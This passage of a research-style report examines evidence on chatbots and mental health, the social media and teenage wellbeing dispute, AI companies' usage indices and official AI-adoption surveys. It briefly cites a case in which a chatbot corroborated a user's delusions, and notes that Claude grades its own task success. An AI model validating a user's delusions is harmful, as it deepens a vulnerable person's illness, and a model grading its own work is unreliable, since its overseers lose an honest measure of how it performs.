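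Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls these cases the tip of the iceberg because staff can record chatbot use only if they know about it. He also thinks staff are getting better at noticing it, which would make recorded cases rise even if the true number stayed the same. The Boston psychiatrist John Torous told Harvard (2026) that after reading the news he had expected a wave of patients with "AI psychosis", but it never came. This is evidence against a large surge at his hospital, though a clinic could easily miss a small increase.

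Reports from the public show what the harm can look like but not how common it is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users and people close to them. About 55% involved delusions, and only 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. These figures don't establish that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, because people chose whether to respond. Families who already knew about a relative's psychosis may have blamed the illness for a relapse and never thought of reporting the chatbot.

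Even in a well-documented case, the cause can be hard to isolate. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* had taken drugs, and the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several influences rather than the primary cause. The review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that such evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

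The studies of patient records don't yet provide the background rate of psychosis. They count patients whose notes connect psychosis with a chatbot. It would be more useful to compare how often psychosis begins among similar people who do and don't use chatbots. Health registers could provide the diagnoses if researchers could link them to chatbot use from before the illness. Long-running national panels could track loneliness, but few are large enough to study an outcome as rare as psychosis.

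OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced undesired responses in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems by 65%, but this measures ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI could measure the effect on users by giving its next safer model to a randomly chosen group a few weeks early, a trial that only AI companies can run. Detecting a 10% drop from a rate of 0.07% would take about two million people in each group, and the two groups together would be roughly half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. A new model might change how much people reveal about their symptoms, so OpenAI would also need some outcomes from outside the chat, such as hospital records from users who agreed to share them.

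## The dispute over social media and teenage mental health

Teenagers' mental health began to worsen in several countries around 2012, while smartphones and social media were spreading. Psychologists still disagree about whether one caused the other. Their dispute is the closest precedent for studying how chatbots affect wellbeing, because researchers faced the same problems of self-selected users, missing baselines and data held by companies.

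A yearly US government survey found that 8.2% of 12- to 17-year-olds had an episode of major depression in 2011 and 15.7% did in 2019. Researchers in Britain, Canada and Australia also found rising distress, especially among girls.

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argued in 2017 that smartphones and social media were largely responsible for the rise in teenage mental health problems, noting that it began around 2012, when most Americans first owned a smartphone. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He thinks social media takes time away from sleep and friends, and exposes girls in particular to constant comparison. He also argues that a rise in many countries at once needs an international cause, which counts against explanations such as American school shootings.

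Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists who study teenagers and technology, consider the evidence weak or mixed. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book, Odgers wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, or small and inconsistent ones. She thinks much of the link arises because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more. According to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, Orben's group found that adolescents with a mental health condition spend 50 minutes longer on social media on a typical day than those without one. Both sides can accept that figure because it doesn't show whether the condition or the heavier use came first.

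Part of the trend may also come from better detection. Corredor-Waldron and Currie found that changes in screening and diagnostic coding explained much of the rise in New Jersey teenagers' suicide-related hospital visits. Hospital coding can't affect how teenagers answer surveys, though they may have become more willing to admit to distress.

### Thousands of analyses of the same surveys

Honest researchers analysing the same large survey can get different answers because they have to choose which questions measure wellbeing, which measure technology use, and what to adjust for. In *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of defensible analyses on three surveys covering 355,358 American and British teenagers.

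The typical link between technology use and wellbeing was negative but tiny. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. The link with wellbeing was nearly as negative for eating potatoes regularly and more negative for wearing glasses.

Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues objected that this average mixed social media with television and other screens, and boys with girls. They also disputed some of the adjustments. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations closer to 0.2. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations.

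More surveys would not easily settle the argument over adjustments. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, says that time on social media predicts essentially nothing about young people's mental health after adjusting for neuroticism, family and school. But social media may increase neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. If it does, adjusting for neuroticism could hide part of the effect, as adjusting for degrees could in the payroll study.

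Researchers in Melbourne tracked nearly 1,200 people from age nine to 19 and found that heavier social media use was followed by "small but noticeable increases in mental health problems one year later", according to Xinhua's *Study in Australia links heavy social media use* (2026). The increases were largest among girls aged 12 and 13. This order makes it less likely that mental health problems simply led to heavier use, but a third factor, such as trouble at home, could still cause heavy use first and depression later.

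A tiny share of variation doesn't by itself mean that social media had little to do with the trend. Height varies mostly because of genes, yet better food has made whole populations taller. For a rough calculation, treat depression as the top end of a bell curve of distress. The US rate then rises from 8.2% to 15.7% if average distress increases by about 0.39 standard deviations. If average social media use rose by one standard deviation, and the correlations are entirely causal, the results are:

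| Correlation | Depression rate in 2019 from this cause alone | Part of the 7.5-point rise explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | About 9% | 1 point |
| 0.20 | About 12% | 3.5 points |

The second row is generous to Haidt and Twenge because it applies the figure for girls to everyone, and it still explains less than half of the rise. But the calculation counts only the effect of each teenager's own use, leaving out any harm from everyone else being on social media.

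### Quitting Facebook alone

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran a randomised trial to avoid the problem of self-selected use (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). They paid American adults $102 to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with people who kept using it. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, but left people less informed about the news. The improvement was much smaller than the correlation between Facebook use and wellbeing would predict, so selection probably accounts for much of that correlation.

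A later trial by many of the same researchers, run with Facebook's parent company Meta before the 2020 election, included over 35,000 people. Leaving Facebook improved participants' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. All three effects are similar to or smaller than the fall in loneliness among people paid to give up ChatGPT.

### A campus before and after Facebook

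Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread college by college. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used its staggered arrival at 775 colleges for a difference-in-differences study. They compared students' answers to a long-running health survey at colleges that had just gained access with answers at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical effect of losing a job. The results suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

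This figure covers all students at a college, including those who never joined Facebook. It depends on the assumption that mental health would have followed parallel trends at colleges that got Facebook early and those that got it late, had Facebook not arrived. Facebook had no smartphone app in 2004 and no news feed until 2006, so its effect on college students then doesn't show how TikTok affects a 13-year-old.

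### Why one person's exit differs from a whole school's

A pupil who leaves a social network may still be affected by classmates who stay on it. Friends may meet less often because they chat online, and the pupil who left may miss invitations sent on the network. An invented example, with effects on wellbeing in standard deviations, shows how much this can matter.

| Situation | From own use | From friends' use | From being left out | Total |
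|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole school uses the network | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.20 |
| One pupil leaves and the rest stay | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| The network never arrived | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trial that paid individual pupils to leave the network would find no benefit, even though the network had lowered everyone's wellbeing by 0.20. Both results would be correct. The trial would help one pupil or parent decide whether the pupil should leave, but a government considering a ban needs the comparison with the bottom row.

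Real students seem to recognise the problem. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average American student would want $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their peers kept it, but would pay $28 for their peers and themselves to give it up together. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. These amounts measure what students prefer, which may differ from what would make them less depressed.

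Friends' use of social media can also help people, for example by making parties easier to organise, so effects on a whole group may be smaller than effects on individuals. Comparing the two Facebook estimates can't show whether this is so, because although they are almost equal, one comes from adults in 2018 and the other from students in the mid-2000s. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's spread across 72 countries with survey answers from nearly a million people and found no sign of widespread harm. However, country averages could easily miss an effect on teenage girls.

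### Daily limits and the Bradford trial

*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments that tested limits of 30 or 60 minutes of social media a day on over 870 young adults. The limits didn't improve mental health, and the vast majority of participants exceeded them. This is good evidence against telling people to use their phones less, but much weaker evidence about social media itself. Even if everyone had kept to the limits and the researchers had pooled all 870 people into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.19 standard deviations or more, which is twice the benefit of quitting Facebook in 2018.

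The most relevant new trial is in Bradford, in northern England. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers will randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups, with a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9 pm to 7 am. Pupils in the other half will install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety.

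Since most of a pupil's friends are probably in the same year, this design should capture some of the group effect that trials of individuals miss. It also enforces the limit instead of relying on pupils' willpower. Almost a decade into the dispute, Orben, who co-leads the trial, told the University of Cambridge that she knew of no high-quality study that had removed or substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s.

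Randomising year groups reduces statistical power, because pupils in the same year resemble one another. If 1% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, 4,500 pupils provide about as much information as 1,900 randomised individually. The trial could then reliably detect an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.09 after adjusting for pupils' initial scores. An effect as large as Facebook's on college students would be at the limit of what the trial could detect. Six weeks may also be too short for friends to rebuild habits they lost years ago. The researchers expect to finish their analysis in mid-2027.

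### Australia's minimum-age law

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. This could in principle test the effects of removing social media from a whole generation, but so far the law has removed little of it.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the law, compares 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and about three months later.

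| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in wellbeing, but the study could hardly have detected an average change, because use fell by just 4.4 percentage points. Even if each child who stopped had gained 0.20 standard deviations, the average would have risen by less than 0.01 standard deviations. In an editorial summarised by the BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba likewise distinguishes a policy's effectiveness from its implementation. The regulator considers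 it too early to judge the law's outcomes.

The fall in perceived use may matter more in the long run, because it could make life without social media less isolating. But perceived use fell by 11 points while actual use fell by four, so children may have been responding to publicity about the law.

The regulator's comparison includes no group that the law didn't apply to. Children usually use social media more as they get older, so a before-and-after comparison probably understates the law's effect. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, instead compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, who should otherwise be alike, and found no detectable effect on daily use. But the analysis included only 87 teenagers near the cut-off, and its 95% confidence interval, from −92 to +83 percentage points, is too wide to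 rule out either a large fall or a large rise.

The same study's raw figures are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A difference-in-differences gives

$$(69 - 78) - (89 - 80) = -18 \text{ points}$$

with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Half of this comes from the unexplained rise among about 100 older teenagers, which may be chance, so −18 is probably too large. Still, the study is weaker evidence that the law failed than its headline result suggests.

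Comparing ages has a deeper problem too, because groups of friends span the cut-off. A boy of 15 years and 11 months probably has friends who are already 16. If the law persuades the whole group to spend less time on Instagram, use falls on both sides of the cut-off and the comparison shows no effect. The design can measure what happens to a teenager who loses access while slightly older friends keep it, but not the group-wide change the law's supporters hope for.

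### What starting late cost

Braghieri and colleagues could study Facebook's arrival because a student health survey had been running since 2000, before Facebook existed. Few researchers had comparable data for younger teenagers and later apps. Long-running surveys tracked teenagers' moods but recorded little about what they did online. By the time researchers started careful studies, it was too late to measure the same children before they joined social media.

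The Australian evaluations have a baseline from before the law took effect. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, a little over a year before it took effect, and the regulator surveyed 4,121 children in the final weeks of that period. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study that took its baseline in the last six weeks and will follow families for 18 months. But one measurement before the law can't show whether the children's mental health was already improving or getting worse. Most of the children were already using social media by then, so these studies can show what happens when access is reduced, but not what a childhood without social media would have been like.

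Researchers also lacked platforms' records of what teenagers did, so they had to ask the teenagers. People are bad at estimating their own use. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the media use people reported and what their devices logged. If the errors were random, a correlation of 0.06 between reported use and wellbeing would imply one of about 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16 for actual use. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the true figure could be smaller than 0.06. Much of the dispute over whether the link is trivial or worrying is about values within that range, and usage logs could have narrowed the range years ago. Facebook had done its own research on Instagram and teenage girls, which the public saw only after an employee leaked it in 2021.

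Researchers have almost no unexposed teenagers to use as a comparison group. A study for the Australian government found that 96% of 10- to 15-year-olds used social media, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The other 4% probably have unusual parents, health or friendships, so they are a poor guide to how the rest would have turned out without social media. Australia's new minimum age law for social media may make research harder. O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) point out in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* that researchers often recruit teenagers through advertisements on the platforms that under-16s must now leave.

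### How chatbots resemble social media, and how they don't

Research on chatbots already faces the same problems of self-selected users, missing baselines and company-held records. The biggest difference is that a chatbot works even if none of your friends use it. Someone who gives up ChatGPT doesn't miss out on their friends' social plans, so researchers should learn more from randomising individuals in studies of chatbots than in studies of Instagram. One person's chatbot use can still affect their friends, and researchers could test for this by randomising whole year groups, as in Bradford.

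Private use also makes chatbots harder to observe. Classmates can see that someone posts constantly on Instagram, but they may not know that someone spends hours each night talking to a companion app. Parents' reports will probably be less useful than they are for social media. Even for social media, the eSafety Commissioner reported that the share of parents who didn't know their child had used it rose from 23% to 33% after the Australian law.

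Facebook's slow spread gave researchers a comparison group that ChatGPT's public launch did not. Researchers could instead compare universities that buy chatbot licences for all their students with universities that do so in later years. This comparison would be weaker because students at universities without licences can already use free versions.

Chatbots are also changing faster than social media. Braghieri and colleagues published their study 18 years after Facebook opened, when its early version had long since been replaced. The Bradford trial will take about a year from first enrolment to results, and a chatbot trial of that length would need to record which model each person used.

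Australia's evaluation may incidentally help researchers study AI's effects, because it also asks children about chatbots and AI companions. The regulator found no statistically significant change in their chatbot use after the law (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23 to 40% of teenagers, depending on age group, said they had spent less time with AI companions since the law, and 8 to 12% said more. There is no sign yet that the law is pushing children towards chatbots, but they have given up too little social media to need a replacement. The regulator plans to follow its 4,121 children for two years. The youngest were ten at the start, and for those who hadn't yet begun using chatbots, it already has data from before any use, which researchers never got for social media.

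## Usage records published by AI companies

AI companies keep records of what people ask their systems to do, and several publish summaries. Anthropic has done so regularly since February 2025 in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. Unlike exposure scores, these summaries show what people use AI for. They are much less informative about whether AI is changing anyone's job, skills or health.

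### From a chat to a statistic

Suppose an accountant pastes a month of sales figures into Claude and asks for a report for her manager. Anthropic's researchers can count this conversation without reading it. Claude reads it and writes a summary that leaves out names and other private details. Software groups the summary with similar ones, and Claude gives the group a description, such as "write business financial reports". The system then drops any group with too few users or conversations, so that an unusual request can't identify someone. This also hides rare uses, some of which might be worrying.

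Claude also matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of about 19,000 tasks across roughly 1,000 occupations. The best match here would probably be a task that accountants do. A shopkeeper who asked for the same report would get the same match, because the match depends on the task and not on who is asking.

Finally, Claude labels how the person worked with it. Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task, and "feedback loops", in which the user asks for changes to the result. Augmentation covers working through a task together, asking Claude to check one's own work, and learning. The accountant's conversation is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation. If she had written the report herself and asked Claude to check it, the conversation would have counted as augmentation. We can't tell from either label whether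 her employer needs fewer accountants.

### What the 2026 editions found

The measures have changed with almost every edition. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added five, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, and whether Claude succeeded. It produces them by asking Claude questions about each transcript.

The March edition compared a week in February 2026 with the previous November. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday that week.

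The latest edition, from June 2026, replaces these one-week samples with continuous sampling. With the new data, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, and that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Researchers using a badly timed one-week sample could easily mistake such a peak for a trend.

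The June edition also records what each conversation produced. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). It groups ordinary chats with Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, and compares them with Claude Code, which writes and runs software. On a five-point scale, users gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chats or Cowork. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

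About a third of the 0.37 points arises because people use Claude Code to produce different things. Anthropic attributes the other two-thirds to people delegating more of the same kind of work. However, this calculation controls for the type of work but not for differences between users. People who choose Claude Code may already have been keener to delegate, so the result doesn't show that the product changed anyone's habits.

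### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The number of work messages still more than tripled, because the total number of messages grew almost sixfold. Companies should publish both shares and totals, because a falling share can be mistaken for falling use.

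Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It labelled the user's goal separately from the AI's action. If someone asks for help with a broken laptop, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the AI's action is to advise someone about technology. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of labels had nothing in common. Anthropic matches each conversation to a single task, so its data can't capture this difference. The difference matters because the AI may be doing something that resembles a help-desk worker's job even though the user has a different job.

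Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes a similar study of 15 million interactions with the company's own products, including the Gemini chatbot. According to TechInformed, Google found use in 68% of occupations, but in the median occupation with any recorded use, only 21% of tasks passed its threshold. Axios' *Google* (2026) reports that the average worker uses AI for 21% of tasks, which is a different claim. The 21% comes from matching conversations to lists of tasks, so it doesn't measure how much individual workers use AI, which may range from an accountant who uses Gemini for most of her work to one who never opens it.

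Axios reports that fewer than 10% of Gemini interactions seemed aimed at automating non-routine mental work, and that Anthropic had found more automation. The published figures don't show whether this is because Claude's users delegate more or because the companies define automation differently.

### Observed exposure

The exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues that the payroll study used rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The company's economists therefore combined those scores with usage records to make a measure called "observed exposure". In simplified form, the score of occupation $o$ is

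$$E_o = \sum_t s_{ot} \, c_t \, a_t$$

Here $s_{ot}$ is the share of the occupation's working time spent on task $t$. The term $c_t$ is 1 if a language model could in theory speed up the task and people use Claude for it often enough at work, and 0 otherwise. The weight $a_t$ is 1 for fully automated use and 0.5 for augmentation. An occupation that spends 40% of its time on a task Claude automates, 30% on a task Claude assists with and 30% on tasks without AI would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

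Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure for this group was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations where it was zero.

Anthropic offers some evidence that its measure improves on the theoretical scores. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of employment growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, while the theoretical scores show no such relationship. This evidence is weak because it compares the measure with a forecast rather than with actual employment growth. Anthropic notes that the bureau's past forecasts have added little to what extending existing trends would predict.

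The employment results come from the Current Population Survey, the household survey that Fairlie and Wu also used. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers has risen slightly relative to workers with no exposure, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so unemployment in the exposed group, which was about 3%, could have risen by almost a third without being detected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026) that newer data had not changed the conclusion by August.

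The unexposed workers are also far from an ideal comparison group. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. The two groups can also respond very differently to a shock unrelated to AI. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in the unexposed group because more of its jobs were in person.

People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. The payroll study, which used a different source of employment data, also found weaker hiring. But unemployment figures by occupation can miss people who never got a first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job.

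Observed exposure is more useful than a theoretical score for finding the jobs where AI is already being used. Like other exposure scores, it is an average for an occupation, and it also depends on who uses Claude. Workers in the occupations Anthropic scores as exposed are paid much more than unexposed workers, while Tomlinson and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.13) between pay and their own score based on Copilot. The two comparisons aren't identical, but Claude's popularity with programmers probably explains part of the difference.

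### More automation without any change in behaviour

If the share of conversations that a company reports as automation rises, existing users may be delegating more, or new users who delegate more may have joined.

The September 2025 Anthropic Economic Index report classed about 50% of use on Claude.ai as automation, compared with 77% of business use through Anthropic's API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. The overall share of automation can therefore rise just because more businesses sign up. For example, if 80 people chat and 20 businesses use the API, each with 100 conversations a month at these rates, about 55% of all conversations are automation. If 60 more businesses join at the same rates, that share rises to about 64%, even though the original users haven't changed how they use Claude.

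| | Chats | API conversations | Automated conversations | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 + 1,540 | 55.4% |
| 60 businesses join and nobody changes | 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 + 6,160 | 63.5% |
| 60 businesses join and both rates fall by 3 points | 8,000 | 8,000 | 3,760 + 5,920 | 60.5% |

In the second row, automation rises by eight points although every original customer behaves exactly as before. In the third row, the headline still rises by five points even though people in both groups are delegating less. The change in the overall share $A$ has two parts:

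$$\Delta A = \sum_g a_g \, \Delta w_g + \sum_g w'_g \, \Delta a_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of conversations, $a_g$ is its rate of automation, and $w'_g$ is its share afterwards. The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of behaviour. In the third row they are +8.1 and −3.0. The company can do this calculation for any groups it can distinguish, but the new businesses may also differ from the old ones. The only complete solution is to follow the same users over time.

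Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 Copilot users. Between April and September 2024, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of all conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users barely changed, and most of the trend came from new users who had different habits from the start. Without that breakdown, the trend could be mistaken for people learning to use the chatbot for harder things.

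Tomlinson and colleagues found that users' goals became more varied overall, with the number of work activities making up three-quarters of them rising from 20 to 28 over nine months of data. But Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users narrowed the range of things they used Copilot for by roughly 10 to 30%.

This error can also affect exposure scores. Microsoft's score counts a work activity only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use, and occupations' scores rose during 2024 mainly because more activities passed that threshold. Changes in who was using AI probably caused the increase. An occupation can therefore seem to become more exposed to AI even if its existing users do nothing new.

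A published usage share can change because new users join or because existing users change what they do. Chatterji and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's shift towards non-work use mainly to changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time. The explanation varies between products, so a change in a share isn't evidence that people's behaviour has changed until someone has checked which one applies.

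In the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or about four points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and other factors. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but also that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that people who had poor results may have left. The Copilot study supports the last two explanations, because its heaviest users already stood out in their first conversations and individuals' rate of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. However, Copilot in 2024 was a different product, and the study followed people for no more than six months.

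### Labels that people would dispute

A model assigns nearly all of these labels, and its labels often differ from the ones people choose. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement between their model and three human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was about 0.51 among the humans and about 0.40 between the model and the humans. Much of the disagreement arises because the categories overlap, so even careful people differ on which ones apply. In the ChatGPT study, kappa was only 0.27 between two human annotators doing a similar task.

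Judging whether a chatbot completed the user's task is harder still. When Hicke and Tomlinson tested this, the kappa between two annotators was 0.25, and the model's agreement with each of them was 0.29 and 0.12. The model often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no real task and had only typed "Hi". Anthropic's measure of success has a further weakness, because Claude judges its own work.

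Random errors don't average out in a large sample if they affect the shares themselves. Suppose a model recognises 80% of automated conversations but also wrongly labels 20% of the others as automated. If true automation rises from 40% to 60%, the published figure rises from

$$0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 44\%$$

to 56%, so the trend looks 12 points high instead of 20. If the company replaces the model with a better one midway, the published share can jump even when nothing else has changed.

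The number of records also depends on the product. Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. A programmer who moves from the chat window to Claude Code can therefore generate many more records for the same work.

### What the conversations leave out

A transcript doesn't show what the user earns, how well they could do the task alone, or whether they are lonelier than a year ago, and it often doesn't show their job. In Anthropic's June survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of Claude sessions. Many managers evidently use Claude for work that the Index classifies under other occupations.

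That survey is Anthropic's first attempt to fill the gap. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of their sessions. People who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about their pay and job security, and just as likely as others to say they were learning more. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasm for AI could explain the optimism, and that people can lose skills while feeling they are learning. The pupils in the Turkish maths trial also overestimated what they had learned. The sample was far from typical of the population. Only 12% of respondents were women, about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions.

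An AI company can link much more data about its own staff than about its users. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Over the same period, junior roles made up a smaller share of the technical positions the company was hiring for. Following the same people rules out changes in the mix of employees as an explanation for the rise in output, but the employees chose when to adopt each tool, and a company that builds AI is not a typical employer. Anthropic has relied on interviews to study other firms. In its *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This fits the payroll evidence, though it comes only from Anthropic's customers.

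Anthropic also has an interest in these results, because it benefits if customers believe that Claude makes them productive and if politicians don't believe that it puts people out of work. Microsoft and Google sell AI too, and all of Tomlinson's co-authors worked for Microsoft during the study. These interests don't make the findings false, and Anthropic has published unwelcome ones, such as the finding that programmers learned less with an AI assistant. But the company decides which questions to study using data that nobody else can see.

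Outsiders can check some of these claims more easily than others. Anyone can repeat Anthropic's unemployment analysis because the household survey it uses is public. TechInformed reported that in March 2026 Anthropic corrected a chart in that paper whose labels had swapped the hiring rates of the exposed and unexposed groups. Outsiders could have found that mistake by redoing the calculation, but they could not find a similar one in the labelling of private conversations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun to draw on Microsoft's scores, which rely on such labels, in its own categories of AI exposure.

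### Common reporting and independent access

Companies could improve their usage records without sharing any conversations. They could publish the number of users and conversations alongside the percentages, with separate figures for each product and for new and existing users. They could also follow a fixed group of users from one edition to the next. When they change a classifier, they could run the old and new versions on the same data for one edition, so that readers can see how much of any change in the results comes from the method.

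Comparing companies would also require common definitions. At present, no one can tell whether Gemini's users really delegate less than Claude's. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all labelled the same few thousand test conversations, the results would show how much their measures of automation differ. Volunteers could donate the conversations. Lee also points out that companies log usage inconsistently, which limits what anyone can infer about the whole population.

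Independent researchers would still need access to some of the original records, under strict privacy controls, to check the labels and ask questions that a company might prefer to avoid. With users' consent, they could also link conversations to pay, exam results or health. They could also follow people across products, which matters because someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude looks like a lost user to one company and a new user to the other, even if their use of AI hasn't changed.

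Public collections of chats aren't a good substitute for companies' own usage records. Researchers built WildChat, a collection of millions of conversations, by offering free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to share the chats. Even among its least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among the least active Copilot users. Hicke and Tomlinson also found large numbers of near-identical prompts in WildChat that seemed to come from automated programs.

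## Official statistics, long-term panels and access to company data

AI companies know what people ask their chatbots but little about those people's jobs, schooling or health. Statistical offices have tracked employment, test scores and illness for decades, but they began asking about AI much more recently, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

### What counts as a business that uses AI

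The main official source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 1.2 million businesses in groups of 200,000. Each business receives it every 12 weeks for a year, and then the bureau draws a new sample. From September 2023 the survey asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions".

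The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured adoption rate promptly rose from about 10% to 17% after the survey question changed. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write adverts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November.

The new wording also changed how industries compare. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the reported rate of AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, an increase of 159%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, an increase of 47%. These figures imply that professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI before the change, and less than three times as likely after it. A researcher comparing job losses with the growth of AI use across industries would think manufacturers had been catching up if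 they didn't know the question had changed.

In the European equivalent, which the EU's statistical office coordinates in 32 countries, firms see a list of eight AI technologies and report whether they use any of them for any purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing or sales and 21% for production. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production.

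The St. Louis Fed used this relationship to predict what share of American firms would report using AI if asked a broader question. From the 7% that reported using AI in production early in 2025, it predicted 34%, and from the 10% in October 2025, it predicted 45%. When firms were then asked the broader question, 17% reported using AI, so asking about more business functions closed only part of the gap. The eight-item list may explain some of the rest, because a manager who doesn't think of speech recognition as AI will tick it on a list but forget it when answering a general question. The Census Bureau could test this by giving the European question to a random half of its sample.

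Other American surveys from the end of 2025 produced much higher figures.

| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
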